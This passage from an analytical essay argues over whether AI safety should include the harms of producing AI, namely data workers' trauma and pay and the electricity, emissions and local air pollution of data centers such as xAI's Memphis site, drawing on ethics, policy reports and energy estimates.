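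If any of these connections is real, longtermist arithmetic makes it important. On the restricted estimate of 10^14 future lives, a production harm that raised the risk of extinction by 1 in 10 million would mean an expected loss of 10 million lives, probably far outweighing the harm it did directly. That would be a reason to study the connection, but it wouldn't show that reducing production harms is a good way to prevent catastrophe, because direct safety work might reduce the risk more for the same money. Greaves and MacAskill raise a similar doubt about bednets. They allow that bednets might be the best way to improve both the present and the far future, but they call this, in another writer's phrase, a "surprising and suspicious convergence".

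## Philosophical arguments about a field's scope and about duties to people harmed

If the next dollar would do more good spent on reducing catastrophic risk than on helping data workers, that would establish that catastrophic risk should take priority. Leaving harms to data workers out of AI safety would still need a separate argument, because most fields include work that few of their members would put first.

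*AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers on AI safety, most of them peer-reviewed, and sorted the risks they address into eight types. The largest group of papers was about noise and outliers, for example classifiers that become unreliable when some of their training labels are wrong. Someone who ranks problems by expected value may well put this research near the bottom, but hardly anyone would conclude that it isn't AI safety.

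The low priority of production harms would justify excluding them from AI safety only if a field should be limited to the topics that deserve its next dollar. Under that rule, the field's scope would change with funding. Priority depends partly on how neglected a problem is, so if governments spent a hundred times as much on catastrophic risk, the next dollar might do more good for data workers. Production harms would then become part of AI safety, even though the harms themselves had not changed.

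Leaving out production harms because they rank low can also make that ranking harder to correct. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that a field's boundaries influence what its members read, whom they work with and whom politicians treat as experts. If safety researchers exclude these harms, few people in the field will know enough about them to notice when the ranking is out of date.

### What Harding and Kirk-Giannini propose

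Harding and Kirk-Giannini ask which concept of AI safety it would be best to have, an approach philosophers call conceptual engineering. They argue for the *Safety Conception*, under which research belongs to AI safety if and only if it is "aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems' development and deployment". They think many safety researchers would agree with this if asked, but often talk and act as though they held the *Catastrophic Conception*, which restricts the field wholly or mainly to catastrophic harms from future systems. They also consider an *Engineering Conception*, which admits only work that uses the methods of safety engineering and so would exclude philosophical work on whether advanced AI would seek power.

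Because the Safety Conception includes development, it covers production harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini mention these only in passing, saying that a safety evaluation might check for environmental harm during training and harm to workers who process data. Their main examples of neglected topics are behavior harms such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy. Elsewhere they describe the field's target as harms "caused by AI systems", which fits a wrongly refused loan better than a labeling contractor's nightmares. So we have to check whether each of their arguments also works for production harms.

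They judge each concept by whether it explains why the central research programs in AI safety belong to one field, and whether it helps to reduce the harm that AI systems cause.

On the first purpose, they argue that the Catastrophic Conception separates research that belongs together. Most technical safety research consists of experiments on existing models, and the methods work in much the same way whatever the size of the harm. For example, a language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training data contained such text. This is a good argument for including hate speech, but a weaker one for including production harms, which share an aim with the rest of AI safety but fewer of its causes and methods. Removing violent text from the training data does not raise a contractor's wages, and may require another contractor to read the text.

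For the second purpose, they imagine three versions of the AI safety community, each using one of the concepts to set priorities and choose experts to advise politicians. The community that uses the Safety Conception ranks projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent, while the other two remove some projects from the list before comparing them. If the ranking is accurate, the longer list can't lead to a worse choice, because it includes every project on the shorter ones.

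Harding and Kirk-Giannini expect readers to worry that catastrophic risk would get less attention under the Safety Conception. They reply that work on catastrophic risk could still come first on its merits, but would "not be prioritized automatically". They suspect it wouldn't come first, though they give no estimate. Their reply doesn't depend on this suspicion, so someone can fully accept the priority claim and still adopt the Safety Conception.

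A person who thinks AI safety exists to prevent catastrophe can object that the second purpose assumes what it is supposed to prove. If the purpose were to reduce *catastrophic* harm, the Catastrophic Conception would have an obvious advantage. Harding and Kirk-Giannini partly answer this objection by arguing that a narrow field may do worse even at preventing catastrophe. Some feared catastrophes, such as permanent political disempowerment, are larger versions of problems that other researchers already study, and technical work is much easier to assess when it concerns systems that exist. They also warn that a narrow definition lets companies talk about safety while resisting effective regulation. Only this last point applies easily to production harms, since a developer could publish research on superintelligence, campaign against labor and pollution rules, and still present itself as a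 leader on safety.

### Specialization, shared methods and a clear mission

Someone who thinks AI safety should leave out the harms of producing AI can argue that people prevent more harm in total if they divide the work. This is a better argument than claiming that those harms are unimportant.

A longer list of options is sure to lead to choices at least as good as a shorter one only if the people choosing can judge everything on it. For example, a fund whose reviewers are all machine-learning researchers might receive 100 proposals about deceptive AI models and 100 about working conditions at labeling contractors. The reviewers could tell a promising experiment on deception from a poor one, but they would have little idea whether a particular union campaign in Nairobi would succeed. If they ranked all 200 proposals together, they might reject a good experiment in favor of a hopeless campaign,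 or a good campaign in favor of a poor experiment. Two funds, each with reviewers who know its subject, would probably choose better.

Specialists also share methods, so people who test models for dangerous capabilities can check and build on one another's results. But preventing production harms requires knowledge of labor law, occupational psychology, power engineering and hydrology, in which few safety researchers have any training. A clear mission lets donors see what they are paying for and makes an organization less likely to drift toward whatever is popular or easy to measure.

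Other safety fields show that it can be reasonable either to include the harms of production or to leave them out. Food safety is mostly about contaminated food and leaves farmworkers' wages to others, without implying that the wages don't matter. Nuclear safety covers a plant's workers as well as its neighbors, because radiation threatens both groups and the same expertise protects them. By that standard, data workers' pay would mostly fall outside AI safety, but their exposure to violent material might fall partly inside. When they label that material for a chatbot's filter, their exposure results from a safety measure.

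Reinforcement learning from human feedback, a method that trains a model by rewarding the answers people prefer, also depends on data work. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023) describes how much of that work developers buy in poorer countries. Anyone who evaluates these methods should count the harms to the people who carry them out, as a fire department counts injuries to its own firefighters.

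The benefits of specialization are a better argument for separate organizations than for a separate field. A laboratory can work only on deception and still accept that someone else's study of data workers counts as AI safety. Dividing the work also helps only if somebody studies data work, and AI ethics researchers, who might seem the obvious candidates, have written few papers about it.

People who work only on catastrophe could adopt a narrower name, such as "catastrophic AI risk", and leave "AI safety" for the wider field. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also reject this, because they intend their arguments to apply to any separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name. But their case is weaker here, because politicians who want general advice on AI safety are less likely to mistake members of a narrowly named field for experts on all of it.

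Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh want a wider field partly for practical reasons. They warn that tying safety to existential risk may exclude researchers who approach the subject differently, mislead the public about what the field does, and make people who doubt that risk resist safety measures in general. Their review of published safety research partly supports them, because much of that research is about ordinary failures of existing systems.

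The review can't show, however, that AI safety includes production harms. The reviewers searched databases for AI papers that used words beginning with "safe", "robust" or "align", then excluded papers that didn't give a clear need for safe AI algorithms as part of their motivation. A study of contractors' working hours would rarely have met both criteria. All eight risk types in the review concern how systems behave or how well people can control them. The review is therefore evidence against defining the field by how severe harms are, but not against defining it by what causes them.

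In *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper that AlgorithmWatch published in September 2025, Müller and Spielkamp present the organization's investigations of data centers and the conditions of workers who train AI as an alternative to longtermist priorities. They don't argue that this work should count as AI safety. They accept that long-term safety research and work on present harms could in theory inform each other, but they think this won't happen when longtermists rely on expected value, because the number of future people will outweigh any present concern.

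They overstate the conflict. Thorstad's corrections show that expected-value reasoning doesn't always favor working on catastrophic risk, and a longtermist can accept moral limits on how to pursue the best outcome.

### Where official documents draw the line

The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, a series that governments initiated at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. Its early editions covered production harms. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) has a passage on "ghost work", the mostly hidden labor behind AI, which mentions graphic content, heavy workloads and harm to marginalized workers. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025), also covered this labor and added that exposure to graphic content can lead to post-traumatic stress disorder. It discussed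 data work in a section on the gap between rich and poor countries in AI research and development, so it treated the subject as part of global inequality. A separate section on the environment covered energy, emissions and water.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is narrower than the 2025 edition. It covers only "emerging risks", which it defines as risks that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. A footnote lists environmental impacts, bias, privacy and copyright among the topics that only the 2025 edition addressed. The new edition also drops the section on the research gap between countries, which contained the passage on ghost work. Data workers still appear in the description of how developers prepare training data, but their labor is presented there as an input whose cost may change with regulation. The section on labor markets covers jobs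 that AI may automate or alter.

Bengio writes in his foreword that the report's scope was narrowed after extensive consultation, because rigorous analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high and because a narrower report complements other efforts, including a new United Nations scientific panel on AI. According to the International Institute for Sustainable Development (IISD), an advisory panel with members from the participating countries helps shape the scope.

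These reasons amount to an argument from specialization, and its success depends on whether others take up what the report leaves out. They do not imply that environmental harm is small, reversible or irrelevant to safety. Bengio and colleagues give examples of broader concerns for other assessments, which include human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy but do not include the environment or data work.

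The new boundary also doesn't separate production harms from behavior harms, because the 2026 edition drops bias, a behavior harm, as a topic. It isn't based on severity either, since the report still covers scams and fake intimate images. Some of the report's analysis would also apply to production harms. Bengio and colleagues explain that companies invest too little in preventing harm that falls on other people, which is as true of a data center's exhaust fumes as of a harmful chatbot.

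The European Union sets the scope of AI safety differently. On July 10, 2025, the European Commission released a code of practice for general-purpose AI, which CSET describes as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. In the safety part, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies commit to identifying and managing "systemic risks" from their most advanced models. Every company's list includes four such risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. None of the four is a harm of producing AI. Gilbert + Tobin, a law firm, reports that the drafters went back and forth over the definition, and that early drafts also included violations of fundamental rights.

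Companies must also look for other systemic risks, and the code lists the environment among the examples to consider. But a risk qualifies only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale along the value chain. Production harms will seldom meet the first condition. For example, reading descriptions of abuse can traumatize a contractor whether they are labeling data for a powerful model or a weak one. Emissions are a closer case, since more capable models have often needed more computation, but an inefficient weak model can have high emissions too. Under the code, irreversibility helps a risk qualify but is not required.

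According to *Energy and resource efficiency*, a page by Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, the EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document energy consumption, and the transparency chapter of the code of practice contains a form for this. Regulators can therefore demand information about a harm of producing AI without calling it a safety issue.

### Duties not to harm

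Defining the scope of AI safety doesn't settle what anyone owes to data workers. An oncologist running a trial has to get informed consent from her patients, even if consent is a topic for ethicists and curing cancer matters more. Similarly, a developer may have duties to data workers even if their treatment falls outside AI safety or ranks low among the world's problems.

Cause prioritization helps people decide how to use resources that they are free to use in different ways. A malaria charity wrongs nobody by buying bednets instead of food. But if one of its drivers injures a cyclist, the charity can't refuse to pay her medical bills on the grounds that bednets would save more lives. Philosophers distinguish the duty to aid, which the charity has toward people at risk of malaria, from the duty not to harm, which it has toward the cyclist. Many think the duty not to harm is stricter and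 limits what people may do to achieve good results. On this view, if a developer has $10 million to give away but owes injured workers $1 million, it has only $9 million to divide among causes. Müller and Spielkamp use a similar idea when they contrast expected-value reasoning with views on which benefits elsewhere can't simply outweigh violations of basic rights.

The philosopher Thomas Pogge applies the duty not to harm others to people far away. In *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002), he argues that citizens of rich countries are harming the world's poor, not just failing to help them. Through their governments, these citizens help impose international rules that foreseeably produce severe poverty, although feasible alternatives would produce much less. He concludes that they owe the poor reform and compensation as a matter of justice. By analogy, the prices and deadlines a developer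 sets for a contractor could harm workers the developer never meets.

Whether something is a harm depends on what it is compared with. A worker who develops a trauma disorder from reading violent material is worse off than before, which is a harm on almost any account. Low pay is harder to classify, because the job may still be better than the worker's alternatives. Pogge asks whether the rules leave poor people without what human rights require when a feasible alternative wouldn't, rather than whether they would be worse off without any trade. By that standard, a developer might harm workers by paying them less than they can live on, even if they are glad to have the job. Critics can reply that this stretches the word "harm" to cover exploitation or unfairness. Even if they are right, a company may have a duty not to exploit people, but an argument based on that duty needs an account of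 fair pay.

A duty never to impose environmental risks on other people would forbid ordinary life, since everyone who drives a car or heats a home imposes tiny ones. A more plausible duty is to keep such risks reasonable and to obey fair rules about them. A company that runs gas generators beside a neighborhood without a permit would probably violate that duty, while one that lawfully draws power from a clean grid might not.

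### Repair and offsetting

Someone who has wrongfully harmed another person usually owes something to that person in particular. If a developer's negligence has left a contractor with a trauma disorder, the developer should pay for her treatment. This duty doesn't depend on scale, neglectedness or tractability, so it is no weaker if few people have her illness or if the same money would treat more patients elsewhere.

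Even the Safety Conception mostly leaves out repair for past harms, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat justice for people whom AI has harmed as a different goal from reducing harm. Improving conditions for next year's contractors would be part of AI safety, but compensating last year's contractors would mostly belong to another field. The developer would still owe them that compensation.

Whether doing good elsewhere can make up for a harm depends on whether it prevents that harm. In *Climate Matters* (2012), the philosopher John Broome argues that people can meet their duty not to harm others through their emissions by offsetting those emissions. If a company emits a ton of carbon dioxide and pays to keep another ton out of the atmosphere, the climate is no worse than if it had done neither.

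Bengio warns that offsets don't always reduce emissions, because it is hard to verify that the reduction wouldn't have happened anyway. Meta, for example, estimated that training its Llama 3 models caused emissions equal to 11,380 metric tons of carbon dioxide, and reported buying a matching amount of renewable energy. If the wind and solar farms would have produced just as much without Meta's money, the purchase didn't offset any emissions. Offsetting also fails for local harms, since cleaning a river in Norway doesn't help a town in Arizona whose wells have run dry.

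Buying bednets can't offset a data worker's trauma in Broome's sense, because she is still just as ill and other people receive the benefit. Funding AI safety doesn't give a developer permission to injure contractors, just as saving five lives a week doesn't give a surgeon permission to run over a cyclist. The contractors would benefit from a lower risk of catastrophe, like everyone else, but cutting each person's risk of death by 1 in 100,000 is poor compensation for a serious illness.

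### Developers, their employees and independent researchers

How far cause prioritization can guide a decision depends on who is making it. A developer that buys data work chooses the material and the deadline, can set minimum pay and protections in its contract with the workers' employer, and profits from the result. It therefore can't treat these workers' safety as one charitable cause among many. The employer shares the responsibility, but the developer is still responsible for its own part.

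A safety researcher who works for the developer has less control, and usually no say over pay. But some researchers design the tasks. *Worker Discretion Advised* (2025) is a study of how to disclose risks to crowd workers who handle sensitive material for "responsible AI" projects. Fifteen of the participants were task designers, 11 from industry and four from academia. Six had worked on adversarial prompting, in which people try to provoke harmful answers from a model, and five on violent and graphic content. Someone who designs such tasks has direct duties to the workers, such as warning them beforehand and letting them stop without losing pay. A colleague who only uses the finished data has weaker duties, perhaps to ask how the company obtained it and to support people who object, but neither researcher has to make production harms her research topic.

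An independent researcher who buys no data work comes closest to the situation that cause prioritization assumes. If she didn't contribute to data workers' injuries, she has at most a duty to aid them, and she may choose to aid someone else instead. This changes if she hires crowd workers herself, as the academics in the study did. She may also benefit from past harm when she runs experiments on a commercial model. Philosophers disagree about whether benefiting from a wrong creates a duty to its victims. Any such duty is presumably small if her experiments don't affect how the developer treats anyone.

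### The consequentialist reply

Consequentialists, who judge actions only by their results, reject the distinction between harming and failing to aid. A person who dies loses just as much whether someone killed her or failed to save her. Suppose a developer can spend $2 million on either protecting its data workers or AI safety. Suppose also that AI safety saves one life per $12,500, the more favorable figure for living people in the invented $1 billion program. Spending the money on AI safety would save 160 lives in expectation, so a consequentialist would do that unless protecting the workers did more good.

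Consequentialists can still recommend firm rules against harming workers, because exhausted workers make mistakes, scandals damage trust, and people who allow themselves exceptions for the greater good tend to choose ones that suit them. A developer that saves money on data work, for example, has a motive to conclude that the harm is worthwhile. But if these are the only reasons for the rules, a reliable enough calculation that the benefits outweigh the harm could justify breaking them.

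In *The Paralysis Argument* (2021), William MacAskill and Andreas Mogensen argue that if causing harm is much worse than failing to prevent it, it seems that we should do as little as possible, because everyday actions have effects far into the future and some of these will harm people. They suggest that non-consequentialists can best avoid this absurd result by accepting a demanding duty to benefit the long-term future. One possible answer is that duties not to harm apply mainly to harm that people can foresee and trace. A developer can predict that some of the people who read about abuse all day will become ill, whereas nobody can tell who will eventually suffer because of a trip to the store.

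Most non-consequentialists think such duties have exceptions, and would let someone break a stranger's arm to save a city. A developer might argue that preventing an AI catastrophe is a similar emergency. But an emergency justifies harming someone only if there is no less harmful way to deal with it. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading AI system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. A developer could therefore spend $2 million more on data workers, adding no more than about 1% to that cost, without spending less on safety.

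Greaves and MacAskill also limit their argument about what people ought to do to decisions where no serious moral constraint stands in the way. If a filter against bioweapons required people to read disturbing text, the stakes might justify asking them to read it, but not hiding the risk from them or leaving them without counseling.

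## Estimates of AI's environmental costs

A developer's duty to keep environmental risks reasonable depends on how large those risks are. Two premises of the exclusion argument, that production harms are bounded and that they are reversible, also depend on this. The first premise helps the argument only if the limit is low, because all of AI's environmental harm is bounded in the trivial sense that the earth holds only so much coal and gas.

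### Electricity, emissions and air pollution

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that compiles energy statistics, regularly estimates how much electricity data centers use. IEA (2026) starts from the number of servers that manufacturers ship and estimates that the world's data centers used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh, or billion kilowatt-hours) in 2025, a little over 1.5% of all electricity. Its central projection for 2030 is about 950 TWh. AI-focused centers would use about 465 TWh of that, more than three times as much as in 2025, which implies that they used roughly 150 TWh that year. Their demand grew by 50% in 2025, compared with 17% for data centers as a whole, according to IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. The agency's newest projections, in its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026, are slightly higher. *CO₂ emissions from data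 centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) gives a figure of about 1,000 TWh by the end of the decade.

The emissions from electricity depend on which fuels generated it. The IEA's *AI and climate change* (2025) estimates that electricity for data centers causes about 180 million metric tons of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.5% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. The estimate covers everything data centers do, including video streaming and online banking, but leaves out their backup generators. The 2026 IEA report projects about 350 million metric tons in 2035.

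Two peer-reviewed papers estimate emissions from AI alone. In *The carbon and water footprints of data centers and what this could mean for artificial intelligence* (2025), Alex de Vries-Gao multiplied estimates of AI's electricity use by the emissions from each unit of electricity, and got 33 to 80 million tons of carbon dioxide for 2025. The IEA's figures imply a similar total, since 150 TWh at the average emissions rate for data centers would produce about 65 million tons. In *Environmental impact and net-zero pathways for sustainable artificial intelligence servers in the USA* (2025), Xiao, Fuso Nerini and colleagues combined forecasts of server production with data on each state's power supply. They expect AI servers in the United States to add 24 to 44 million tons a year by 2030, depending on how fast the industry expands.

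Air pollution requires another method, because a ton of soot does more harm upwind of a city than in a desert. *The Unpaid Toll* (Han, Wu and colleagues, 2024) estimated the pollution from making AI chips, from the power plants that supply US data centers and from the centers' backup generators. It used a model from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to calculate where the pollution would travel, how many people it would make ill or kill, and what that would cost. Its high estimate for US data centers in 2030 is more than $20 billion in health costs and about 1,300 early deaths. Most of the $20 billion is the value that regulators place on preventing those deaths. Like the IEA's total for emissions, this estimate covers all data center activity, not only AI.

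### Masley's comparisons

Masley, who calls the footprint of chatbots a "non-issue", argues that large numbers like these mislead people, and summarizes his case in *A few meta points on my posts on AI and the environment*. He says people who worry about their own footprint should compare their AI use with everything else they do, not with something as light as a web search. Those who worry about data centers should compare them with other industries, because anything that hundreds of millions of people use will look enormous beside one person's life. He adds that a ton of carbon dioxide from an old steel mill does as much damage as a ton from a new data center, although only the data center makes the news. He thinks environmentalists should focus on the changes that help the climate most, since some help thousands of times more than others.

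Ordinary chatbot use adds very little to the average American's carbon emissions. The 2026 IEA report cites company figures of 0.24 watt-hours for a typical text prompt to Google's Gemini and 0.34 for ChatGPT. At the higher figure, someone who sends 100 prompts a day uses about 12 kilowatt-hours a year, which causes around 5 kilograms of carbon dioxide at the average rate for data centers. The average American is responsible for roughly 14 tons a year, so the prompts add about 0.04%.

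People now use AI for heavier work, however, such as agents that carry out tasks in many steps. The IEA estimates that an agent built on a reasoning model can use about 50 watt-hours per task, though it considers this figure rough and counts only the electricity used by the main chips. At that rate, 20 tasks a day would cause around 160 kilograms of carbon dioxide emissions a year, or about 1% of the average American's total. That is no longer negligible, though it is still far less than the emissions from a return flight across the Atlantic.

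The environmental impact of a single prompt is also a poor guide to that of the whole industry. The IEA calculates that 10 billion queries a day, about as many as all the world's internet searches, would use less than 4 TWh a year, even at a high estimate of one watt-hour each. That is under 1% of what data centers consume. The rest of the planned capacity must be for other uses, such as training models, generating video and running agents, and the companies that publish per-prompt figures haven't said how they will divide it.

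Masley's comparison with other industries therefore gets no support from the comparison with a person's footprint, but it holds up fairly well for the climate at present. Aviation emits about five times as much carbon dioxide as all data centers, and steelmaking more than ten times as much. But the IEA notes that data centers are among the few sectors whose emissions will grow through 2030. Preventing a ton of emissions may also be cheaper at a planned data center than at an existing steel mill, because the company can still choose the data center's site, power supply and cooling system.

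Masley describes data centers as a tiny and efficient part of the world's energy use that nonetheless puts unusually concentrated demand on local grids. According to the IEA, data centers account for 1.5% of electricity use worldwide, but for as much as 20% to 30% in some of the places where they cluster. In the United States, 19 of the 21 very large AI data centers that the agency studied are within 65 kilometers of a city of at least 100,000 people.

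A teacher who accepts Masley's figures replies in Interrupted Thoughts' *Follow Up on AI Use Environmental Concerns* (2025) that when a rich town blocks a data center, the company may build it where residents have less political power and regulators pay less attention. Masley counts tax revenue as a benefit to the host community, but the teacher doubts that residents always benefit from it, especially in countries with heavy foreign debts. On this view, AI can account for a small share of global environmental costs and still involve a serious injustice. *Towards an Environmental Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (van Uffelen, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2025) provides terms for this complaint by distinguishing three kinds of justice, none of which a worldwide total measures: distributive justice (who gets the benefits and burdens), procedural justice (who takes part in the decision), and justice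 as recognition (whose interests society's norms take seriously).

### The gas turbines in Memphis

The best-known local case is Colossus, a data center that Elon Musk's company xAI opened in southwest Memphis, Tennessee, in 2024. The local grid couldn't immediately supply enough electricity, so xAI brought in gas turbines. In April 2025 the Southern Environmental Law Center, a legal group that opposed the turbines, counted 35 of them in aerial photographs. They had a total capacity of about 420 megawatts, and xAI had no air permit for any of them. County officials had treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without a permit, a position the law center disputed.

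At full power, the turbines would emit around 2 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, or 0.005% of the world's emissions from burning fuel. By Masley's comparison with other industries, the site hardly matters. But the law center estimated that the turbines could also emit 1,200 to 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year, which would probably make xAI the largest industrial source of these gases in Memphis. Nitrogen oxides irritate the lungs and help form ozone, the main ingredient of smog. The American Lung Association had already given the county an F for ozone. The nearest neighborhoods, including Boxtown, are mostly Black, and their residents have lived beside heavy industry for decades.

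There is less evidence about the effect on residents. TIME reported in 2025 that researchers at the University of Tennessee had found that peak nitrogen dioxide levels near the site were 79% higher than before xAI arrived. Tests commissioned by the city that June found no dangerous levels of the pollutants they covered, but they didn't cover ozone. Neither result shows how many people became ill because of the turbines.

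In July 2025 the county gave xAI a permit for 15 turbines with a combined capacity of 247 megawatts. According to TechCrunch, the permit limits nitrogen oxides to 87 tons a year. Per megawatt, that is about an eighth of the law center's lower estimate for the turbines without a permit. Masley says he would change his mind about AI if problems like the one in Memphis "couldn't be easily fixed with strict regulation and pricing", and the permit suggests that engineers can fix much of the Memphis problem. But the permit came about a year after the turbines arrived, and residents breathed the emissions in the meantime. They had no say in the decision and received little of what Colossus produced, so both the distributive and the procedural complaints seem justified, whatever the site's share of global emissions.

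Memphis is an unusually bad site. Most data centers take their power from the grid, but the power shortage that led xAI to use turbines is common. In *Key questions on energy and AI*, a presentation for the IEA, Kauf (2026) estimates that the gas plants planned at US data centers total 47 gigawatts, more than 100 times the capacity of the turbines in Memphis. Land clearing or construction has begun at about a fifth of these projects.

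### A yearly damage figure

Emissions measured in tons of carbon dioxide are hard to compare with other harms. In *Artificial Intelligence Needs Environmental Ethics*, Baum and Owe (2023) suggest the social cost of carbon as one way to judge whether an AI system is worth its energy. The social cost of carbon is the total damage, in money, that one more ton of carbon dioxide will cause over the following centuries. To estimate it, economists model how much the ton will warm the climate and how that warming will affect deaths, harvests, energy bills and coasts. They then count each dollar of damage for less the further in the future it falls.

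The EPA's last full estimate, from 2023, is $190 per ton for emissions in 2020, assuming a discount rate of 2% a year. The estimate is $340 at a rate of 1.5% and $120 at 2.5%. (In 2025 the Trump administration told agencies to use such figures only where the law plainly requires it, so agencies no longer use the estimate in most decisions.) The table multiplies these costs by the emissions estimates above.

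| Emissions in one year | At $120 per ton | At $190 per ton | At $340 per ton |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI only, 2025, low estimate (33 million tons) | $4 billion | $6 billion | $11 billion |
| AI only, 2025, high estimate (80 million tons) | $10 billion | $15 billion | $27 billion |
| All data centers, IEA's 2025 estimate (180 million tons) | $22 billion | $34 billion | $61 billion |
| All data centers, 2035 projection (350 million tons) | $42 billion | $67 billion | $119 billion |

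The last row is probably too low, since the EPA's cost per ton rises for later emissions. Longtermists have a reason to prefer the right-hand column. Many of them reject discounting future people's well-being merely because it comes later, and a lower discount rate raises the estimated damage from today's emissions. Anyone who appeals to future generations in arguments about extinction should also count them when estimating the harm from carbon emissions.

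The middle figure for all data centers, $34 billion a year, is large but small compared with the harm of extinction. At $7 million per life, the lowest value that Shulman and Thornley use, it is equivalent to about 4,900 lives. A 1-in-1.6-million chance of losing all 8 billion people now alive would be just as bad in expectation. If AI poses even a 0.1% risk of extinction a year, the expected harm is more than a thousand times the climate damage from data centers. The calculation applies an American value of life to the whole world, but at $1 million per life the equivalent chance of extinction would still be only about 1 in 230,000. These figures support the premise about stakes without counting future generations.

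These estimates aren't enough to decide where the next dollar should go, because that depends on how much it costs to reduce the damage. Suppose a data center can avoid a ton of emissions for $50 by buying power from a new wind farm. Each dollar then prevents almost $4 of damage, so the purchase easily passes the cost-benefit test that governments use.

The yearly figure also leaves out a good deal:

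- the deaths and illness from air pollution, which could cost more than $20 billion a year in the United States alone by 2030
- emissions from backup generators, from making chips and from constructing the buildings
- water use and mining
- damage from climate change that the EPA couldn't put a price on, including much of the loss of species and many of the risks of abrupt change
- who suffers the damage, since a dollar lost in Boxtown counts the same as a dollar lost anywhere else
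- everything people do with AI, from finding more oil to saving energy

Most of these omissions make the figure too low. Counting every data center as though it existed for AI makes it too high.

### If computing keeps growing

These estimates describe AI as it is now or as the IEA expects it to be soon. Many people who put catastrophic risk first think transformative AI, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, may arrive within years or decades. Training such systems or running millions of copies of them would presumably take a great deal of computing. A fair comparison of their catastrophic risks with AI's environmental harms would therefore count the environmental harms of these systems, not just those of AI in 2025.

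Computing power is already growing much faster than the IEA's electricity projections might suggest. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. But the IEA, using Epoch AI's data, finds that leading processors have also become more efficient, doing 30% to 40% more work per watt each year. If both trends continue, the electricity that each year's new chips need will grow by about 80% to 90% a year.

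The IEA doesn't expect growth this fast to last. Its central projection has shipments of AI chips rising only 2.2-fold between 2025 and 2030, or about 17% a year. The agency points to physical limits. A gas turbine takes around five years to arrive, a grid connection can take five to ten, and factories can make enough high-end memory for at most about 25 gigawatts of AI servers a year through 2027. Local opposition also delays some projects. These are good reasons to doubt that electricity use will rise very sharply before 2030. But the IEA says that the limits will loosen after that and that demand could then exceed its projection.

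If the electricity use of AI-focused data centers instead keeps growing by 50% a year, as it did in 2025, it would reach about 1,100 TWh in 2030 and 8,700 TWh in 2035. The 2035 figure is more than a quarter of the electricity the world uses today. At current emissions per kilowatt-hour, these centers would emit 3.8 billion tons of carbon dioxide in 2035, equal to 11% of today's emissions from burning fuel. That year's emissions would cause about $710 billion in damage, 21 times the present figure for all data centers.

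Even this would add little to global warming by 2035. The data centers would have emitted about 11 billion tons since the start of 2025. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate science, estimates that 1,000 billion tons warm the planet by about 0.45°C, so 11 billion would warm it by about 0.005°C. That could still cause some $2 trillion in damage, because even tiny changes in temperature affect everyone on earth for a very long time. On the same assumptions as before, $710 billion a year is equivalent to roughly a 1-in-80,000 chance of extinction. After ten years of such growth, the harm would not be small, but one could still argue that a catastrophe would be worse.

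The objection becomes much stronger if AI speeds up the whole economy. The IEA has modeled a modest version of this, in which AI makes many office tasks more productive. Energy demand in 2035 would be only 1% to 4% higher than without the boost, because most of the growth would be in services and in rich countries, where extra output takes relatively little energy. In *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023), Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu consider whether AI that can replace most human labor could make the world economy grow around 30% a year, about ten times faster than it does now. They find this plausible but don't think anyone should be confident of it. At that rate, the economy would be almost 14 times as large after ten years. Even if the energy needed per dollar of output fell by 10% every year, far faster than it has in the past, energy use would rise almost fivefold.

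Clean power would still leave a limit on such growth, because nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. Humanity now uses about 20 trillion watts, and the heat from this has almost no direct effect on the planet's temperature. Nuclear or fusion plants producing 100 times as much would release about 4 watts of heat per square meter of the earth's surface, roughly the heating effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere. Solar panels would add less heat, since they mostly capture energy that would have warmed the earth anyway.

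In that scenario, running AI systems and the economy around them could itself cause a global catastrophe. Baum and Owe say only that the environmental implications of far more advanced AI "could be profound", and nobody seems to have estimated how likely such a catastrophe is. It would also depend heavily on who or what controls the AI systems, so research on keeping them under human control might do more to prevent it than any current limit on data centers. But people who think explosive growth is likely can't cite today's footprint as evidence that AI's environmental costs are bounded, because their own forecast implies that the bound could be very high.

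### Efficiency, clean power and climate benefits

AI now uses less energy for the same work, but its total electricity use has still risen. The IEA reports that the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, and Google reported a 33-fold drop for its text prompts in the 12 months to May 2025. These gains led people to use AI more often and for more demanding purposes, an effect economists call the Jevons paradox. Efficiency may still make transformative AI possible with less computing than people now expect.

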